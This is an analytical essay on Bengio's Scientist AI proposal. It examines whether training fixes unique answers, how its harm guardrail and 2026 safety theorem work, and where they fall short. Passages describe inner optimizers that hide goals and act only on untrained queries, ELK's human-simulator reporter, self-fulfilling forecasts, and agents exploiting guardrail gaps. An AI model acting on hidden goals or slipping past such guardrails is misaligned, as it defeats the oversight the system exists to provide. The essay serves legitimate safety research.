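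The Scientist AI's answers should average over all plausible theories. Suppose two theories of the river explain the town's records equally well and are equally probable. Under one, opening the floodgates tonight floods the campsite with probability 0.4, and under the other it never does. The target posterior is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. Ordinary training selects a single explanation that fits, so the resulting model might match either theory and output 0.4 or 0. Bengio and his co-authors consider avoiding this kind of arbitrary confidence one of the main safety advantages of their approach.

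### The claim in four steps

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. If two answers to a query scored equally well on the training objective, a system with a hidden goal could choose the one that served that goal without increasing its training loss. The Scientist AI proposal is meant to remove that choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that the only possible output at the global optimum of training is the uniquely correct probability. It acknowledges in the next sentence that a real network will only approximate that optimum, and the research plan includes reducing the resulting errors.

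The argument from the objective to the answers that people receive has four steps:

1. Every query has exactly one target posterior.
2. Only a predictor that gives the target posterior for every query minimizes the training objective.
3. The trained network is close to that predictor.
4. The answers it gives in use are therefore fixed.

### Premises with probability zero

A query has no target posterior if its premise has probability zero, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. Suppose someone asks whether the bus will be late on a morning that is both entirely foggy and entirely clear. The answer q has to satisfy 0 × q = 0, which is true for every number.

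The Scientist AI proposal makes an explicit exception to this claim for queries with impossible premises. It compares this case to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction, and warns that a hidden process could exploit the resulting freedom in the answer. The guardrail is supposed to detect such premises and reject the query.

A premise can also have probability zero without being contradictory. Suppose two buses arrive independently, each equally likely to come at any moment between noon and one o'clock. A passenger hears that they came at exactly the same moment, and asks how likely it is that they arrived after 12:30.

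One way to find an answer is to suppose that the buses arrived less than a second apart, then shrink that gap towards zero. Such near-coincidences are equally likely throughout the hour, so the answer approaches 0.5. Another way is to suppose that their arrival times, in minutes past noon, differ by less than 1%, then shrink that percentage. This allows a gap of about 6 seconds at 12:10 but about 30 seconds at 12:50, so the weight of each moment is proportional to the time since noon, and the answer approaches (60² − 30²)/60² = 0.75.

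Both calculations start from the same prior and condition on the same event, so neither the prior nor the event gives a reason to prefer one answer. This is an instance of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The disintegration theorem does not remove the paradox, because it provides conditional distributions for a chosen measurement, and the difference between the two times is a different measurement from their ratio. The passenger's question has a definite answer only if it specifies whether the coincidence was found by measuring the difference or the ratio.

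The fog query in the rain example does not have this defect, because its target is 0.25 and the only zero is the query's probability under the training query distribution. A guardrail that rejects impossible premises would therefore accept it.

The proposal would also let the guardrail reject premises that have a very small probability, especially if harm could result. But a premise can be improbable just because it is detailed. A scenario with 100 independent yes-or-no details, each as likely as not, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ even if nothing about it is unusual. A fixed threshold could therefore reject many ordinary, detailed questions and still accept a common question that was absent from training.

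### Several causal theories, one posterior

An online essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that data alone cannot identify the correct causal model unless the learner makes causal assumptions or takes actions. Bengio makes a similar point in an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Even infinite observational data can fit several causal models, and he gives this as a reason to keep all of them instead of picking one.

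Suppose a warning light at the bus depot is on 40% of mornings. The bus is late on 70% of those mornings and 20% of the others, so it is late on 40% of mornings overall. The light may make drivers slow down, or a dispatcher may switch it on after hearing of a delay. If the manager switches the light on herself, the probability of a late bus is 0.7 under the first explanation and 0.4 under the second.

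If both explanations fit the log equally well and have equal priors, the target posterior is 0.55, however long the log becomes. An analyst who gave the slow-driver explanation a prior of 0.9 would have a target of 0.67. So the objection is compatible with the claim that each query has one target for a given prior and dataset, but it shows that the target can depend heavily on the prior and can poorly predict what will happen when somebody acts.

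A commenter on the essay points out that useful causal assumptions are easy to find: causes generally precede effects, and people usually describe causes correctly. The essay's author answers that a system relying on what people have already written about causes would be an index of knowledge rather than a scientist. Neither disputes that an experiment, such as switching the light on at random for a few weeks, would help. The proposal allows for experiments, but humans would run them and add the results to the data.

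### Two rules that fit every training answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that, apart from undefined conditional probabilities, its training objectives have a unique solution. But a well-defined query with zero weight is another exception, as fog was in the bus example. The second step therefore needs positive weight on every query that someone may ask. (The GFlowNet losses that the proposal mentions have a similar gap.)

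The alternatives at a zero-weight query can be systematic rather than random. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two rules that agree on all the training data but disagree on important queries outside it. In the paper's example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. A second network, the reporter, uses the first one's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

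Humans have to supply the training answers, so they use plans simple enough for them to understand what happened. A reporter can answer all the training questions correctly in two ways. The direct translator puts what the prediction network has inferred about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

| Situation | Part of training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
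|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Included | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond in plain view | Included | No | No |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a convincing false image | Left out | No | Yes |

The two reporters have identical loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

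Extra penalties can fail to separate the two. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explain that a human simulator can earn this reward by using the prediction network's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations consistent with the video, which makes its answers more varied but no more truthful.

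### Asking what is true instead of what people say

The Scientist AI would address this problem partly through how engineers prepare its data. If a document contains the claim X, the system records as fact only that someone wrote X. The truth of X is a latent variable, which the data do not settle directly, and is one possible cause of what the person wrote. Users would then ask whether X is true rather than whether someone would say so.

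In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the network would learn the difference between facts and people's claims from statements that engineers can mark as facts, such as proven theorems, the outputs of computer programs and scientific measurements. In psychology or politics, nearly all the data consist of what people have said, so whenever the network explains why somebody made a claim, training would also force it to give a probability that the claim is true.

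This gives queries about truth some weight in domains without verified answers, which is better than never asking them. But the training signal is indirect. It favours probabilities that help explain the documents and are consistent with one another. On some topics, "X is true" and "a well-informed person would believe X" may explain the documents about equally well.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, relies on language to generalize the distinction. He argues that a network that has learned about many properties of the world through sentences should understand sentences about properties it has never seen. Asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift, and he suggested tests to compare it with their meaning in ordinary language models. Bengio and colleagues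 later listed this kind of generalization among the premises that still need validation.

### Synthetic queries

A better way to address the shortage of training queries, also in the proposal, is to simulate them with a world model. It can generate as many examples as the available computers allow, including dangerous situations that are rare or absent in real data. Developers of self-driving cars already use simulated traffic for this purpose. Bengio and his co-authors conclude that computing power, not data, limits how accurate the inference machine can become.

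This could close the gap in the second step completely, at least for queries made up of discrete statements. Suppose an engineer simulates complete situations from the same world model that defines the target, then picks at random which facts to state as the premise and which to ask about. If every such choice has a positive chance, every premise with positive probability under the world model has positive weight. Only premises with probability zero are left out, and the target is undefined for those anyway, so the proposal needs no exception beyond the one it already makes.

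How often each query comes up would still matter. A premise with 40 independent yes-or-no details, with both answers equally likely for each, comes up about once in a trillion simulated situations, even if the engineer always states those 40 facts. Each further detail doubles the number of situations needed, so a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only about ten details. The engineer can also choose rare premises deliberately, as with the floodgates, but must then know which ones will matter.

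For nearly all detailed queries, then, a good answer depends on what the network learned from other queries. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that guardrails will face questions "very different from what they've been trained on". He expects a system that learns causal mechanisms to answer them better, because mechanisms such as the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change. His argument again relies on the shared-mechanism premise, and it holds only if the mechanism is shared and the network uses it in its answers.

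### Theories that the search misses

Simulated examples also inherit the world model's mistakes. Suppose the world model has found only the theory under which opening the floodgates is safe. Every simulated opening then leaves the campsite dry, so an inference machine trained on these examples will learn to answer 0 instead of 0.2. More examples from the same world model bring it closer to 0. The inference machine's objective has a unique minimizer in this case, but that minimizer gives the wrong answer.

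*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges the problem and compares the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. A good theory is a high place, but the searcher learns the altitude only at the spots it visits. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where to look next, but only a search that visits every spot is guaranteed to find every mountain.

In the earlier essay, Bengio calls missed theories the really serious danger. Wrongly including a theory that predicts harm makes the system too cautious, but checking the theory against data can expose the mistake. A missed theory can lead to a confident prediction that a harmful action is safe, and sampling from the network itself does not reveal the omission. He recommends a more exploratory search and giving the system all the theories humans have proposed, so that any theory still missing would be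 one that humans had missed too.

To handle smaller errors, the proposal would attach a confidence interval to each probability. If the estimated risk of flooding the campsite is 0.5% but the interval extends to 3%, a guardrail with a 1% limit should reject the plan. This works only if the intervals are wide where the network is unreliable. An interval learned from errors on training queries has the same weakness as the answer when training never includes the query.

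80,000 Hours asked Bengio whether the method would carry over from the hard sciences to areas such as psychology. He said it could fail by lacking confidence, in which case its probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1. Some networks behave like this, including those whose answers drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. But the Gaussian inference network became almost certain on the inputs where its answers were worst.

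Bengio's 2025 talk gives a more formal reason for trusting confident answers. He considers a system that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the worst it can do is answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, so people can trust it when it answers "true" or "false". Uncertain events fit this scheme if the question is about their probability. For example, "the posterior probability that the campsite will flood is between 0.15 and 0.25" is either true or false, even though the flood is uncertain.

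The argument is about answers in the limit, which a strictly proper objective determines only for queries with positive weight in the training distribution. So the argument requires either a training distribution that gives every query positive weight or a further premise about how the network generalizes.

### Answers that change what they predict

Once trained, the Scientist AI would keep no memory between queries, so the same query would always get the same answer. This would be true even if the training objective had not determined that answer. But an answer can change the event it describes, and then several answers may be correct.

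Suppose a candidate wins with probability 0.9 if the system publishes a forecast above 0.5, because voters trust it, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. A published forecast of either 0.9 or 0.1 would then be correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recognizes that a pure predictor could in effect choose between such self-fulfilling prophecies. It suggests asking for the probability of a win assuming the forecast has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. That question can have a single answer, say 0.6, but publishing that answer would raise the probability of a win to 0.9.

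In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio describes a different solution, which makes publication part of the query's premise. The network answers one query about what happens if the system publishes 0.9, and another about what happens if it publishes 0.1. Each query has one correct answer, and the guardrail determines what to release.

Both solutions add queries that ordinary records rarely contain, such as forecasts that nobody sees. A simulator can generate these queries. If it does not, the training loss does not determine their answers, even though the queries are meant to keep the system from influencing events.

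## The 2026 safety argument: covering harm queries and the rarity of dangerous predictors

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues turned the claim that each query has one correct answer into a formal requirement on training. Whether training meets this requirement depends on which queries it covers. They also argued that a predictor that has not yet met the requirement is very unlikely to be dangerous. This argument depends on how rarely errors combine to cause serious harm, so it could hold even for queries whose answers the training objective leaves open.

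### A unique minimizer over a family of queries

The formal argument starts from a fixed family of queries of limited length. Each query consists of a premise and one statement, and the predictor gives the probability of the statement given the premise as a number between 0 and 1. The training objective, J, must be zero if the predictor gives the target posterior for every query in the family, and positive otherwise (Requirement 3.34). The family must exclude queries with impossible premises, because those have no target posterior.

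A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts up to a given length, so the family of queries is finite. An engineer can give every query a positive weight, for instance by drawing them all with equal probability. Full support is therefore possible, without the complications of continuous barometer readings.

Bengio and colleagues also require J to be an average over the training query distribution:

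J(Q) = Σₓ π(x) Jₓ(Q)

Suppose Jₓ, the penalty on query x, depends only on the answer to x and is zero only at the target. A predictor can then answer a zero-weight query wrongly while J stays at zero, as with fog in the bus example. This violates Requirement 3.34, so an averaged loss of this kind meets the requirement only if training gives positive weight to every query in the family. This condition is an inference from the two requirements combined.

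A penalty that links several queries, like the product rule in the bus example, could also determine the answer to a query, but only if training applies the penalty to that query.

### A minimum total weight for harm queries

The guardrail relies on harm queries, which are questions about how likely a specified harm is if the system releases a given answer, or if it withholds one. Bengio and colleagues require the combined training weight of the harm queries to reach a minimum that the designers choose (Requirement 5.17), but they set no minimum for individual queries.

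Suppose 10¹² harm queries equally share a total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 10⁻¹⁴. If the excess loss is 0.001 nats, the average divergence over the harm queries is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 nats, which is a useful limit. But for any single harm query, the bound ε/π(x) is 10¹¹ nats, which rules out almost nothing.

The floodgate error, an answer of 0.001 where the correct probability is 0.2, had a divergence of 0.88 nats. A predictor with the same excess loss could make an equally large error on about 113 billion of the trillion harm queries. A training run of a trillion examples would include only about 1% of them.

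The designers could also distribute the total weight unequally. If half of the harm queries shared the whole 0.01 and the rest had zero weight, training would still meet the coverage requirement, but the averaged loss would not constrain the answers to the other 500 billion harm queries.

Bengio and colleagues say that the zero-loss target fixes the predictor's answers to harm queries, and that the loss reflects the total disagreement with the posterior on them (Remark 5.18). Both statements are true with equal weights, but a small total disagreement only weakly limits the error in any one answer. If half the weights are zero, a predictor can reach zero loss while answering the zero-weight queries wrongly. The remark therefore needs both the unique-minimizer and coverage requirements.

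Setting a minimum for each query would not help much, because a trillion queries cannot all have a weight above 10⁻¹².

### Convergence on the queries that people ask

The case for the predictor's accuracy separately assumes that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries with an error larger than some margin falls to zero, and that the margin also shrinks to zero (Assumption 4.13). Bengio and colleagues use this to show that confident errors become rare. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the floodgate answer counts as a confident error, because the definition covers any answer below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1, or above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9.

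Every confident error is off by more than 0.05, so once the margin falls below 0.05, the assumption implies that the share of such errors goes to zero. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumption, which concerns the deployment query distribution λ, whereas the training loss is an average over π. If the network in the rain example gives a wrong answer for fog, the assumption fails no matter how low the training loss becomes.

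Full support, meaning that every query has positive weight, would close this gap in the limit. As the excess loss goes to zero, the answer to each query converges to its target, so the share of wrong answers goes to zero under any fixed deployment distribution, including one very different from π. Assumption 4.13 therefore follows from full support and training that reaches zero excess loss, although Bengio and colleagues state it as a separate assumption. They describe carrying accuracy from training to deployment as a problem of minimizing the objective, which is correct if the objective covers the deployment queries.

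Real training stops before that limit. Bengio and colleagues accept that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries (Remark 4.15). They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested, and suggest using wide confidence intervals where safety is at stake.

A query that is rare in ordinary use may become common if somebody looks for it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an AI agent trained separately by reinforcement learning might find cases that the guardrail gets wrong, and he called a fully adversarial contest hopeless. He would train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent does not learn to exploit queries on which the guardrail is uncertain. The 2026 safety argument does not cover adversarial queries. When an adversary chooses the queries, λ depends on the predictor's mistakes, so convergence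 under a fixed λ gives no protection.

### When an error becomes dangerous

A predictor can have unconstrained answers without having a hidden goal. The bus network that answers 0.01 for fog misleads passengers, but its answer isn't adapted to making them late. To pursue a goal, a predictor would have to give answers that work together to bring about an outcome. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a sign of this when a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach.

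In a 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated the idea with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes the same point about networks with random starting weights, which are very unlikely to have the coordination that a persistent goal needs.

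The formal argument measures danger through the guardrail. For each answer, the guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm, p, if the system releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], by α or more.

Suppose the campsite floods with probability 0.001 if the system stays silent, and with probability 0.2 if it tells the council that opening the gates is safe. The log-odds are −6.9 and −1.4, an increase of 5.5. A guardrail that limits the increase to 1 should withhold the answer. If the predictor gives 0.001 in both cases, the calculated increase is zero, and the guardrail lets the answer through.

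Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a second limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They calculate this increase with the target posterior, so a predictor that underestimates its own effect can still count as dangerous.

Even the exact posterior might fall outside A_safe. If each of 100 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a harm and the effects add up, the total increase of 10 raises the harm's probability from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the exact posterior stays within A_safe. Under that assumption, a predictor that converges to the posterior is safe in the limit. Their main theorem deals with predictors that have not converged.

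### Loss bands and the main theorem

The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands, each containing the predictors whose training loss falls in the same narrow range. It then bounds the share of dangerous predictors with two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any band.

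The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is a sum over the bands B:

Pr(dangerous) = Σ_B Pr(B) × Pr(dangerous | B) ≤ Σ_B Pr(B) × C_bad × R_shell = C_bad × R_shell

The last step works because the band probabilities add up to one. If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad = 1,000, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. But the theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, and if C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

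The case for a small R_shell rests on harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is serious damage to many initially healthy users. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this takes 100 wrongly approved replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

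0.01^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the resulting protection covers anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck.

Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly for a realistic network. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Randomly initialized networks almost never predict well, so sampling more of them reveals little about the low-loss bands that training is supposed to reach. The researchers suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling particular energy levels might help.

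### Errors that leave a predictor in its band

A wrong answer to a zero-weight query does not change the training loss, so it does not move a predictor to another band. The bus network that outputs 0.01 for fog is in the same band as the network that outputs 0.7. If a harm depends only on answers to zero-weight queries, even the band with zero excess loss can contain dangerous predictors, and reducing the loss does not make them rarer.

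For those queries, the safety argument must rest on the initial distribution of answers and on how training on other queries changes those answers. Suppose the 10,000 chatbot answers all have zero weight in the training loss, and their starting values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that they all start below 0.01 is again 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The errors are therefore extremely rare at initialization, but the training loss does not keep them rare. Training on other queries could move all 10,000 answers together, because they share the network's weights.

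Requirement 3.34 excludes zero weights, but very small weights have nearly the same effect. Suppose each of the 10,000 queries has a weight of 10⁻¹⁴, and the predictor makes an error of 0.88 nats on each. Together they add only 8.8 × 10⁻¹¹ nats to the average loss. If the bands are a millionth of a nat wide, the predictor will almost always stay in the same band. With these weights, a coherent pattern of harmful errors hardly affects the loss, although Bengio and colleagues describe such a pattern as high-loss behaviour.

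An appendix analyses rarity within a band geometrically. It treats a predictor's errors as coordinates in a high-dimensional space centred on the target. In the simplest case, the objective penalises errors of the same size equally, so the predictors in a narrow band are spread evenly over a sphere. If there are 100 dimensions and errors in two of them matter for the harm, those two account for 2% of the squared error on average. The probability that they account for at least half is 0.5⁴⁹, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

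(The appendix's general bound for this case gives 2 × 10⁻²⁸, which is too small to be an upper bound on the exact value. The two arguments of its divergence appear to be in the wrong order. Swapping them gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, which is a valid bound, and the probability still falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.)

Bengio and colleagues warn that the result weakens if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which the loss hardly changes (Remark B.4). Low-weight queries create such directions. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, and the two harm-relevant dimensions each have a ten-thousandth of the weight of any other dimension. The sphere then becomes an ellipsoid that is 100 times longer in those two dimensions, which typically account for about 99% of the squared error instead of 2%. In the extreme case of a zero-weight query, the loss doesn't change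 at all in that direction.

Large errors are not necessarily harmful, since a predictor may just as easily exaggerate a risk as understate it. The calculation shows only that the geometry of the loss no longer makes large errors on harm queries rare. Whether these errors combine into a dangerous pattern depends on how the answers vary together.

### Training without rewards for consequences

Even if dangerous predictors are rare at the start, training could make them common. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause in the world (Requirement 3.36). This excludes both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing among saved versions of a network by their errors after deployment.

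The prohibition also covers future accuracy. Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for making good predictions indefinitely could benefit from answers that bring it more computing power or make the world easier to predict. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio attributed recent misbehaviour by AI agents partly to rewards for outcomes and partly to imitation of text by people who were pursuing goals. The Scientist AI's training is meant to avoid both.

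Formally, the requirement is a symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a forecast of an upward step makes that step more likely. The rules stay the same if up and down are swapped, so a forecaster with no stake in the outcome should treat the two directions alike. If it favours up when the number is at 5, it must favour down equally at −5. Such a forecaster cannot steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because that would require favouring up at both 5 and −5.

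It could still steer the number towards zero, which stays the same when the directions are swapped. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit. They require only the training process and its objective to be symmetric, because a network with random starting weights almost certainly won't be.

This means that no training signal favours an unconstrained answer for being harmful, or corrects it if it is. The answer can change only as a side effect of training on other queries, and C_bad has to account for any harmful pattern in those side effects.

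The starting weights therefore matter a lot. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training from scratch, although his team may first fine-tune existing models because that is cheaper. In a fine-tuned model, habits from imitation or reinforcement learning may persist in the answers that the new objective does not determine. Those habits could reflect earlier rewards for consequences even if the new objective has none.

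### Errors with a common cause

The exponent of 10,000 in the chatbot example comes from treating errors as independent. But a network computes all its answers with the same weights, so one defect can cause many errors. The table compares independent errors with a case in which one predictor in 1,000 has a defect that causes all of them.

| Errors needed for the harm | Share of predictors if errors are independent | Share if 1 in 1,000 has a common defect |
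|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.001 |

If the errors all come from one defect, a harm that needs 10,000 errors is about as likely as one that needs ten. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in principle, because their geometric argument counts only the effective number of independent errors. The open question is how large that number is in a real network.

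A common and easily acquired defect could make the guardrail fail. Suppose the predictor answers 0.3 to every unfamiliar harm query, much like the networks whose answers drifted towards a constant. It then predicts the same probability of harm whether or not the chatbot's reply goes out. The predicted increase is zero, so a guardrail that uses the comparison rule with a positive limit approves all 10,000 replies. If the replies are harmful enough, this predictor is dangerous by the theorem's definition, although it has no hidden goal and its behaviour is very simple.

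Starting values near 0.5 would not prevent this. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such values make dangerously low estimates of harm less likely. That is true of each estimate alone, but if both estimates are 0.5, the comparison still shows no increase. This objection is an inference from the comparison rule. A simple remedy is for the guardrail to also block any reply whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.01.

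Separate checks would also help with common defects, to the extent that the checks do not share those defects. *AI Safety* (September 2026) describes the Scientist AI as one component of a wider safety system and recommends supplementing its risk estimates with varied and partly independent controls.

The first row of the table differs because a single error is not rare even when all errors are independent. In the floodgates example, one answer of 0.001 is enough to flood the campsite. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument any harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing power. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, also says that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes and is not an absolute guarantee. A predictor can therefore satisfy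 the theorem and still be unsafe to use for a decision that depends on one rare query.

### Goals that show only on unfamiliar queries

A hidden goal could be the common cause of many errors. An inner optimizer is a goal-directed process that forms inside a network during training and whose goal the training objective does not specify. It might answer familiar queries correctly and pursue its goal only on unfamiliar ones.

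Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors must form a coordinated pattern to cause the harm, whether they come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary approximation error, and that such patterns are rare within each loss band. But a single process could produce the whole pattern, so the pattern's rarity depends on how often that process arises, not on how many errors it causes. A randomly initialized network is still unlikely to contain such a process, because the process would have to represent a goal, recognize when to act on it, and work out which answers serve it.

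Their other reply involves a second model in the Scientist AI, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might explain a query. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and can average over them to reach its answer. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden agenda either to appear in the explanations, where people can inspect it, or to make the stated probabilities inconsistent, which the training loss penalizes. They acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, so this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

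The loss penalizes inconsistencies only on the queries that training covers. Suppose two networks give the same answers and explanations throughout training, but one contains an inner optimizer that acts only on queries that training gives zero weight. Both networks have the same loss, so the objective does not favor the honest one. The remaining protection is that training never rewards the harmful outcome, which makes such an optimizer less likely to develop.

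Training might still favour such a process indirectly. It selects for accuracy and coherence, and if the internal machinery that helps a network predict plans also helps it make them, dangerous networks could become more common without any reward for harm. Bengio and colleagues regard any such correlation as accidental and expect it to be limited, but propose a way to look for it. Researchers would take networks with similar losses and check whether features available to the optimizer, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, predict which networks behave dangerously. To detect goals that affect behaviour only on unfamiliar queries, they would have to judge the networks on queries that training did not cover.
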